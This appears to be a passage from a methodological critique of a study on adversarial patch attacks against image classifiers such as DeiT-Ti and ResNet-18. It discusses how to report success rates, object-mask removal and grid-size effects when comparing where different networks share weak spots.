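The most serious objection concerns networks that are weak nearly everywhere, like DeiT-Ti. Such a network's map could correlate only weakly with ResNet-18's, and the normalised score could be meaningless, even though a patch in the centre would work well against both. The plain success rates therefore have to appear next to the scores. An attacker may care only about those rates, but they don't show that the second network has a hot-spot.

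Removing the object mask can also discard some of the shared weakness the study is looking for. If every network fails when a patch covers the dog's head, that is a shared weakness in any ordinary sense, but it would only partly survive the removal, because the mask treats all parts of the object alike. The study should therefore report the correlation both before and after removing the mask. The first correlation shows whether the networks are weak in the same places, and the second shows whether they are weak in the same places for some reason other than the object's position.

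The normalised score also depends on the size of the grid. Trying more positions can only raise B's success rate at its best position, which tends to lower the score even though the networks haven't changed. Scores from studies with different grids therefore can't be compared, and a low score on a very fine grid may mean only that the exact best position is hard to match. Repeating the calculation with the best 16-pixel region instead of the best single position would show whether the networks are weak in the same area but at different exact positions.
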